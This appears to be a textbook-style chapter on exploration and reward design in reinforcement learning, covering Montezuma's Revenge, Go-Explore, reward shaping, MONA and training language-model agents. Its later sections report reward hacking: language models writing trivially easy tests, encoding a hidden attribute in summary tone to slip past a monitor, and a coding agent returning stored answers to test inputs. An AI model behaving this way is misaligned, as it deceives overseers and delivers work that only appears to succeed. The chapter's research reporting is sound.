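### The first room

Joe starts on a platform at the top of the first room, and the first reward is 100 points for a key that hangs on the left. To reach it, he has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump from the rope to a ledge on the right and climb down a second ladder. He then has to cross the floor, jump over a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and jump for the key. He earns nothing until he reaches the key, and he loses a life if he falls too far or touches the skull. The next reward is 300 points for carrying the key back up to one of two doors.

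*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the route to the key at about 70 decisions. A decision usually lasts four frames, or a fifteenth of a second, so a player who knows the way can reach the key in about five seconds.

DQN learned many Atari games well but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge (Carlson, 2026, *TopoExplore*). *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents without a special exploration method stayed at or below 2,500 points and never finished the first level, even after up to 22 billion frames, or more than 11 years of play. The tree search UCT scored 0, although it could plan inside the emulator, the program that simulates the Atari console.

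### Bonuses for unfamiliar images

The count-based bonuses from the six-state river don't work directly here, because almost every screen differs from earlier ones in some detail.

In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. Their agent learns a model that gives every image a probability based on the images it has seen so far. If ρ is the probability of an image before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ is the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is

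N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the model simply counts, and an image has appeared once in 100 frames, then ρ is 1/100, ρ′ is 2/101 and N̂ is exactly 1. The formula is useful for images the agent has never seen but that resemble many it has. The model already assigns them a fairly high probability, and one more example hardly changes that, so the pseudo-count is high and the bonus is small. The agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms with this bonus and two without it.

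Random network distillation (RND), from 2018, doesn't need probabilities. One neural network, f, has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to predict those numbers from the images the agent sees. The bonus for reaching state s′ is the prediction error:

‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²

The second network predicts well for familiar images and badly for unfamiliar ones. RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. By 2019, the best bonus methods averaged about 11,500 points, and one of them finished the first level in a tenth of its runs.

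### Why endless noise defeats a novelty bonus

Suppose an agent explores a maze that contains a television, and the agent's bonus is the squared error of its predictions. A corridor soon becomes predictable and stops giving a bonus. If the television shows the rolls of a fair die, the best prediction is always 3.5 and the squared error averages 2.9 however long the agent watches. The television gives a larger bonus than any familiar corridor, so the agent stays in front of it. Counting images has the same weakness if the screen shows static, because each frame is new.

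Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the improvement in the predictions instead:

bonus = expected log error before the latest update − log error now

The agent earns nothing on average from the die, since practice doesn't improve its predictions. It earns a bonus from a new corridor only while it is still learning the corridor.

They tested this with a car that has to build up speed to leave a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. Noise cut the share of states the agent visited from 77% to 67% with their bonus, and from 46% to 28% with RND. A bonus designed to ignore whatever the agent can't influence did worst, falling from 91% to 13%, probably because the agent's own action triggers this noise. Without noise, four of the other six methods visited more states than theirs.

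Montezuma's Revenge has no such television. Hou and colleagues report that their agent reached a meaningful score in that game within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

### Return first, then explore

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that bonus methods had two other problems, the first of which they call detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one and then wanders into the eastern one. It has already used up the bonus along the first half of the western maze, so when it finishes the eastern one, no bonus leads it back to where it stopped. The agent may also have forgotten the way.

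The second problem, derailment, comes from the random actions that agents use to try new things. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time gets through 70 decisions without a random action in only about one of every 1,600 attempts. Many random actions are harmless, but a single one on a rope can be fatal. With fewer random actions, the agent returns more reliably to a place it has reached before, but tries fewer new things once it arrives.

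Go-Explore separates the two activities. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a situation from the archive, favouring those it has rarely picked or that recently led to something new.
2. Return to it without any random actions.
3. Play on at random.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one is shorter or scores more.

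To decide whether a situation is new, the program shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey. Two screens that shrink to the same image count as the same situation. The program returns to an earlier situation by restoring a saved state of the emulator, so it doesn't have to replay the game up to that point.

If the route to a reward has seven stretches, and random play gets through each one once in 100 tries, an agent that starts over every time succeeds about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. An agent that always continues from the furthest point it has reached needs about 700 tries. Go-Explore needs more than that because it divides its effort among everything in its archive, but it never has to get through all seven stretches by chance in a single attempt.

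The search produces a list of actions that works only if the game runs identically each time. A second phase turns this list into a policy. The agent first practises from a point near the end of the recorded route. Each time it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back a little, until the agent can play the whole route from the beginning. In the final test, the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time, so the agent can't rely on a memorised sequence.

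In 2019, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge. With domain knowledge, it averaged 666,474 and its best run passed 18 million. This knowledge gave it a better description of each situation, which included the position of the player's character, the room, the level and the rooms where he found the keys he is holding.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) made the image-shrinking adjust automatically during the search. The average score without domain knowledge hardly changed, at 43,791. When people told the algorithm which features of the screen mattered, the average rose to 1,731,645, which is about 40 times the score without that knowledge and above the human world record of 1.2 million.

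Restoring saved states requires a simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable requirement because researchers usually train robots in simulation too. They tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. Go-Explore learned to succeed in 99% of trials, while PPO and a bonus method that grouped situations in the same way as Go-Explore found no reward in a billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a variant that uses a learned policy to return to a chosen state. It doesn't need to restore saved states, but the agent may again fail to reach the state it is returning to.

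An archive still doesn't guarantee that the agent looks everywhere. Carlson's TopoExplore gives extra weight to saved situations at the edge of an area that the agent has walked around but never entered. It found the goal in 167 of 189 artificial worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore. It scored no higher than Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge, because the game has few such areas.

### Pitfall: penalties that stop the search

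Pitfall, another Atari game, has 255 rooms but only 32 positive rewards. A player can gain at most 112,000 points, an average of 3,500 per reward. Players lose points to hazards such as rolling barrels.

An agent that has never found a treasure has received only penalties. If each attempt to explore incurs a 100-point penalty, exploring is worthwhile only if the agent finds an average treasure more than once in 35 attempts. If it finds one in 1,000 attempts, exploring loses an average of 96.5 points per attempt, while standing still loses nothing. Ecoffet and colleagues report that agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start, much like the agent that stayed at the bottom of the river.

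In Pitfall, a novelty bonus has to outweigh the penalties, and RND, which relies on such a bonus, scored −3. Go-Explore adds new places to its archive even if it loses points reaching them. The 2019 version still scored above zero only when it was given the player character's position and room number, and it then scored 59,494. The 2021 version averaged 6,954 without that information, slightly more than an average human, and 102,571 with it. Many of Pitfall's rooms look alike, so Go-Explore probably stored different rooms as the same place when it relied on shrunken images of the screen.

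### A search with 128 copies of the game

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, use RND's prediction error in a different way. Instead of training an agent to seek out high errors, they use the error to decide which games are worth continuing. Their program, GowU, runs 128 copies of the game in four groups:

1. Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for a short stretch, which in Montezuma's Revenge lasts 5 to 15 steps. It stops early if it earns points.
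2. If Joe loses a life, the program replaces that copy with a duplicate of the group's best surviving one. The best copy is the one with the most points, and the prediction error breaks ties.
3. If every copy in a group has died, each goes back to an earlier saved state.
4. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group continues from its best copy.

Most copies have the same score for long periods, so survivors are usually chosen by prediction error. When the researchers chose survivors at random instead, the search failed to complete the first level.

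Mhammedi and Cohan use a path that forks at every step to illustrate why duplicating survivors helps. One branch continues the path, and the other leads into a maze where four of every six moves are fatal. A single player choosing at random chooses correctly at 20 forks in a row about once in a million attempts.

Now suppose many copies play at once, and a share x of them is on the right path. Half of these stay on it and half enter a maze. All of them survive this step, while only a third of the copies that were already in mazes do. After duplicates of random survivors have replaced the dead, the share on the right path is

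x′ = (x/2) / (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x/(2 + 4x).

The share of copies on the right path falls from 100% to 50%, 37.5% and 32%, and then levels off at 25%. With 128 copies, about 32 are still on it at any depth. The amount of play needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the path instead of doubling at every fork.

This works because wrong turns are quickly fatal. On a lock where a wrong press looks just like a right one until the end, no copy dies early, so duplicating the survivors doesn't help.

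In Montezuma's Revenge, the search used 400 million frames per run and found routes worth 98,249 points on average. Training policies on these routes, with the same backward method as Go-Explore, took another 15 to 20 billion frames, far more than finding the rewards had taken. The policies averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 in Pitfall.

Mhammedi and Cohan adapted the method to each game, although they describe it as free of domain-specific knowledge. In Pitfall, the search treated every penalty as a death, so it abandoned any copy that lost points. They also switched off the game's 20-minute clock during the search by writing to the emulator's memory. These changes are small, and the final policies played with the clock on, but treating penalties as deaths removes much of what makes Pitfall deceptive.

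### A room that pays forever

The search also found a previously unknown bug in Montezuma's Revenge. In a room with a torch and a rolling skull, Joe can jump left from a rope and touch the skull's platform. If he is carrying a key, the key disappears and he earns points. The key in the first room comes back after a while, so he can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely.

This traps a program that always continues from the copy with the most points. Each trip adds a little to the total, so the program keeps choosing copies in the loop and never explores the rest of the temple. To stop this, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that recognises the room and the jump, and marks the copy as dead.

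The loop probably earns less than good play. If the trick gives as many points as an ordinary door, each loop earns 400 points, including those for the key. If each loop also takes at least as long as the first walk to the key, about 280 frames, the agent earns at most about 1.4 points per frame. Go-Explore with domain knowledge earned about 4.3 points per frame within the 400,000-frame limit. The bug is therefore a deceptive reward, like the small reward at the bottom of the river.

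Another known trick lets Joe stay in a treasure room and collect 1,000 points repeatedly. Mhammedi and Cohan discard any test game with 30 such rewards in a row. But they allow policies to wait near the first room for its key to reappear, which they consider a feature of the game, and some of their highest scores come from this. High scores in Montezuma's Revenge therefore depend partly on which loops researchers allow.

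### Learning skills without saved states

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, plays one ordinary game at a time and never restores a saved state. It learns skills that last many steps, so it makes fewer decisions, which shortens the search.

To find useful skills, a neural network learns to describe each screen by numbers that change slowly during play. Screens that follow each other closely get similar values. If a narrow door connects two areas, one number might be low throughout the first area and high throughout the second. For each number u, Wayfarer learns one skill that raises it and one that lowers it. The reward for the first is

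u(later screen) − u(earlier screen),

and the second has the opposite sign. A skill that raises the number in this example takes the agent through the door, even if the game awards no points for it.

A clock also changes slowly, but no skill can affect it. Wayfarer therefore learns its numbers from features that help identify which action it took. This filters out much of what happens regardless of its actions.

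The agent then chooses between single actions and skills according to the points it expects from each. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a handful of skills can replace the 70 decisions on the way to the key. In the detective game Private Eye, after 6% of the training, one skill reached a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to get. The skills also work in new places. Two that Wayfarer had learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge used ropes and ladders and avoided skulls in rooms it had never seen.

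On ten difficult Atari games, Wayfarer's median score was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. Learning skills made the median 2.5 times as high halfway through training, though it raised the mean by only a fifth. In Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer beat the three agents it was compared with, but not the human score. In Pitfall, it learned to cross a deadly pool and climb out of holes, but neither it nor the other agents earned a positive return.

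| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Restores saved states in training | Game-specific help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | No | None |
| Wayfarer | Human score or less | 0 or less | No | None |
| Go-Explore, 2021 | 43,791 | 6,954 | Yes | None |
| GowU | 196,312 | 101,972 | Yes | Bug detector; penalties count as deaths |
| Go-Explore, 2021, with domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | Yes | Position and room; also level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge |
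| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 | – | – |

The methods that restore saved states score far higher, but the comparison isn't even. Wayfarer trained on 200 million frames per game, around a hundredth of what GowU used, counting GowU's policy training. RND and GowU are closer in one respect, since both use the same measure of novelty. GowU scores 24 times as high as RND, which suggests that a good measure of novelty is of limited use to an agent that can't reliably return to places it has found.

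### Craftax: each reward brings the next within range

Craftax is a dungeon game that researchers built to test learning agents. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and armour, learns spells and descends through the dungeon to a final boss on level 8. Each of the game's 67 achievements gives a reward the first time the player unlocks it in an episode. Harder achievements give larger rewards. According to *The Craftax Benchmark*, the project's website, one of the game's creators needed about five hours to unlock all of them in one run.

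In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) measured how far an agent gets by chance. She ran an untrained network, which acts almost at random, for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. It made wooden pickaxes fairly often, placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements.

She then trained a network from scratch with PPO, adding an LSTM so that the agent could remember earlier steps. PPO has no archive and no novelty bonus. After 20 billion steps, the agent earned 71% of the maximum return. It made armour, cast fireballs and fought its way down to level 6.

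Cornelisse explains how this is possible using reachability, meaning how likely the current policy is to unlock a new achievement by chance. At first, the agent happens to collect wood and make a pickaxe. PPO makes the successful actions more likely, so after some training the agent makes a pickaxe early in most episodes. It can then mine stone, and random variations in its play often lead to the achievements that need stone. Learning those makes the agent more likely to reach the next ones.

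The intermediate rewards in Craftax serve much the same purpose as Go-Explore's saved states. Go-Explore restores the early part of the route, while the policy in Craftax learns to repeat it reliably and then has to find only the next step by chance. Montezuma's Revenge has no such rewards on the way to the key.

A thousand episodes can't show that chance would never unlock the other 53 achievements. An achievement that is unlocked in 0.3% of episodes would still be missing from 5% of samples this size. Twenty billion steps are enough for two million episodes of 10,000 steps, so an event with a one in 100,000 chance per episode would happen about 20 times. Some of the 53 may therefore have been possible to unlock by chance from the start. The achievements deep in the dungeon almost certainly weren't, since they require many of the earlier ones.

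Short-term and long-term gains still conflict when rewards are closely spaced. Cornelisse points out that gathering material for armour exposes the player to monsters now but makes the dungeon safer later. An episode can last 100,000 steps, so the agent may get the benefit long after it makes the armour.

### The Minecraft diamond

In Minecraft, a game about mining and building in a randomly generated world, a player similarly has to make a series of better tools to get a diamond. For years researchers used this task to test learning over long periods. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2023, was the first program to get diamonds by learning from scratch, without recordings of human players. It learns a model of the game and trains its policy mostly on sequences that the model predicts.

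DreamerV3 earned 1 point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Each item before the diamond helps the player get a later one, so the rewards led the agent toward the diamond. It still had to learn how to carry out each step, but it didn't have to discover that it needed sticks to get a diamond.

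Its 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of human play and never played the game during training. The recordings solved much of the exploration problem, because people had already found the diamonds. Dreamer 4 also used rewards for intermediate items, which the researchers identified in the recordings. It got a diamond in fewer than 1% of its test episodes.

By October 2026, AI agents had finished Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four language-model agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Nobody assigned them roles or gave them a plan. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players and shared what they learned through chat and a common memory.

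They had iron tools after 14 minutes and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They died 605 times, but a player who dies in this game can keep playing after losing time and equipment, and the agents recovered each other's belongings. The researchers timed 13 milestones to describe the run but didn't use them as rewards. The agents also didn't have to discover the order of the steps by chance, because a general-purpose language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft.

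## A boat race and a bicycle: added rewards that lead away from the goal

The closely spaced rewards in Craftax helped an agent reach places it would almost never have reached by chance. Researchers often try to get the same effect by adding rewards of their own. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly but is hard to learn from. Experts often replace it with more frequent rewards, which they design by trial and error. An agent can collect many of these stand-in rewards without getting closer to the goal.

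### A boat that didn't finish the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, but the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The AI company OpenAI used it to test learning agents, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that return after a boat hits them. It circled there, timing its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

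The agent in the six-state river settled for a small reward because it hadn't found the large one, and better exploration solved the problem. In CoastRunners, better exploration would only have led the agent to the lagoon sooner. OpenAI reports that circling scored more than was possible by completing the course normally, so the agent chose the policy with the higher return, and the mistake was in the choice of reward. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

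OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish, or letting people rate some of the agent's runs. It also suggested inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that such a reward could be wrong in a new setting.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Rewarding progress directly can fail too. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

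Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer but loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away on each lap, earning 60 points. After 17 laps it has earned 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding to the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal. An obvious correction is to subtract a point for every metre the agent moves away, which reduces the total for each lap to zero. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this rule.

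### Potential-based shaping

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be the negative of the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its normal reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal.

To see why, follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted extra rewards:

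[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last. After T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. In an endless episode, it shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The value of every action, under any policy, therefore changes by the same amount:

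new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, the ranking of the actions doesn't change. A policy that falls slightly short of the best return still falls short by the same amount. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proves this another way, by showing that subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation gives the Bellman equation for the new rewards.

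Klassen also gives a small example in which a bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal after the last one. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 points for each forward move before the goal. The table compares this bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, with no discounting. The bicycle starts at the first position, goes forward twice and then returns.

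| Move | Original reward | With a bonus of 3 for moving forward | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Whole loop | −4 | +2 | −4 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gains 2 points per loop, so doing one more loop before finishing always raises its total. With potentials, the agent loses 4 points per loop, as it did originally.

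Discounting can hide this flaw. With the simple bonus and a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 103 and looping forever about 51. At 0.999, the values are about 106 and 500, respectively. A bonus that works well when tested on a short-sighted agent may therefore lead a more far-sighted agent to never finish.

If the designer leaves γ out of the extra reward, the agent can gain by going in loops. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent gets 3 for each step forward and loses 3 for each step back. The gains come before the losses, so each loop adds about 1.1 points to the discounted return. With γ included, each loop adds exactly zero. The designer also needs to set the potential to zero when the bicycle falls over and the episode ends. Otherwise, the agent gets a larger bonus for falling near the goal than for falling far away.

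### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn any faster. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The best action then has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem.

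In practice, designers have to guess the potential. Klassen describes a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent 10 squares from the goal needs roughly 10/0.8 = 12.5 moves, so −12.5 is a reasonable potential. This works less well if a long wall is in the way, because a potential based on distance favours squares next to the wall, and the agent has to learn to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

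Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. Good potentials therefore give the agent a head start, while poor ones put it at a disadvantage until experience corrects its estimates. In the six-state river, higher potentials upstream would have had a similar effect to optimism. The benefit can also be small, as it was for PPO in the MiniGrid levels with extra rewards.

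Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. Adding a potential for progress around the CoastRunners course wouldn't stop the boat from circling, because circling would still have a higher return than finishing. OpenAI would have had to remove the points for targets or make finishing worth more than hitting targets indefinitely.

### Google's advertisements

Companies face a similar problem when they judge a change by its immediate results. Showing more advertisements on a search page can raise revenue at once. But *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post on Google's research, explains that a company that shows more ads has to use worse ones. Over time, people look at the ads and click on them less. Google's researchers call this ads blindness.

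A company normally tests a change with an A/B test, which gives one group of users the old version, A, and another the new version, B. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% immediately, but users gradually become 8% less likely to click. Revenue eventually falls to 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its original level, a loss of 3.4%. If the gap between users' present and final behaviour shrinks by a factor of e every 60 days, a two-week test still ends with a gain of about 3%. The gain disappears only after about 54 days.

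Running the test for longer isn't enough. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect of a change also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small variations can be larger than the slow change in users' behaviour. They used two methods to separate them:

1. After the test, both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what they saw during the test. The drawback is that the company has to wait until the end, which can take months.
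2. During the test, a third group also sees version B, but Google picks different users for it every day. These users have nearly always seen version A before. Comparing them with the group that has seen B throughout shows how much that group has changed so far.

Google identifies users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. In ten tests of different changes, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve.

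Each study usually took about three months, so the researchers had very little data for predicting long-term effects. They therefore used simple models based on quickly available measures. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that what mattered was the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked, including how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they led to were.

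In 2011, Google changed its ad-ranking formula to account for ads' long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. Their experiments compare groups of users, so they don't show how advertisers respond to a change.

Google's new ranking formula counts both an ad's immediate revenue and its estimated effect on later clicks. That estimate came from measured outcomes, which took years to collect. The formula resembles adding an estimated value to an immediate reward, although no learning algorithm was involved.

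### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Google made its decisions more far-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training agents to be less far-sighted when their rewards may be faulty. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of maximising the sum of all future rewards, a MONA agent chooses the action that maximises only

immediate reward + approval.

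The approval is an overseer's score for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, has to judge this without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from a step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to exploit.

This is a kind of reward shaping, but the designer deliberately gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If the original reward favours a loophole, the designer wants the best policy to change.

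Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

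In the second, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model did about as well as a model could without using nationality.

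The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, and each step costs 0.01. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn 2 points, which is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the results for agents trained with PPO from the original study's data, and adds an experiment in which a trained model provides the approval.

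| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval in this task comes from the value function of a policy that already behaves correctly, so the 99.9% shows what MONA can do when someone already knows the correct behavior. With learned approval, the agent usually did neither. Heath attributes this to too little training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. It is too early to say how well learned approval works.

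Even when the approval is good, an agent trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant plan if the overseer doesn't see the point of its first step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

It also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests. The method also works only if the approval doesn't depend on real outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent learned to pass the nationality to that copy.

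An overseer who is also short-sighted creates another problem. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this already happens when companies train chatbots on which of two answers people prefer. People may prefer an answer that agrees with them, even if another would help them more over the following months. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer a mode trained on later outcomes, such as regret or progress towards a person's goals. These outcomes are hard to measure, and training on them brings back the problem of working out which part of a conversation caused them.

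### Language models and visible rewards

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on a simplified boat race on a grid. The agent earns a visible reward for entering an arrow tile in the right direction, while a hidden score measures progress around the track. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini spent the end of one race moving back and forth between two squares, repeatedly collecting the same reward. Its reasoning mentioned this movement, but it continued.

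The instructions didn't mention a race, so this was partly a misunderstanding. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before acting, scored 48 without that instruction, so the track contained enough clues to infer the goal.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. Before training, these models did poorly on both scores. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward but a hidden score close to zero. They had learned to go back and forth. The smaller ones did the same, and a bonus for varying their output didn't help.

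The researchers attribute this to poor exploration, because the models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap. But the models also had little visible reward to gain by changing. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 points of visible reward by completing laps, hardly more than the 22 from going back and forth, so even an agent that had tried both might not have learned to race.

In another task, models had to cross an island to reach a goal. The designers took away a point for every step to make the models hurry. Most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, because drowning ended the episode and was the quickest way to stop losing points.

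Tests play a similar role for programs that write software. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from building a small data-reading tool to building an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that used those features together. For a database, a visible test might check whether it can join two tables, while a hidden one might also require it to group and filter the result.

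The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of results, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them, and more attempts didn't reliably help.

Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, but that label is probably too broad. An agent that tries to build a working database but makes mistakes combining its features would show the same gap. In a much clearer case of reward hacking, an agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, produced 2,900 lines that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers.

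Training doesn't always produce such behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to provoke it with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of loophole. This was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models that learn to cheat on one problem tend not to start cheating on others, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models do so much more readily.

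## Language-model agents: one verdict after thousands of steps

Software tests have a major advantage as a reward: a computer can run them and return a pass or fail without a human judge. Companies now train language models on many tasks whose outcomes a computer can check. The model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, or works through many turns of searching, running code and reading the results. At the end it receives 1 for success or 0 for failure.

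*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this kind of training and gives typical lengths. A school-level mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, and a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents that use tools take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

### Scoring attempts against each other

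A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy-gradient method. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score that depends on how the others did:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success scores 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure scores −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

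Every token in an attempt gets the same score. If an agent fails because of one wrong tool call on turn 3, the 40 sensible turns that follow also score −0.58. A pointless detour in a successful attempt scores +1.73, like the rest of that attempt.

If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Eight successes also teach nothing. How often this happens depends on how hard the task is for the model:

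| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |

### At most one bit per attempt

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this kind of training provides very little information for the computing power it uses. He compares it with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text.

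In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Once the model can predict most of the text, each token still provides about 3 bits.

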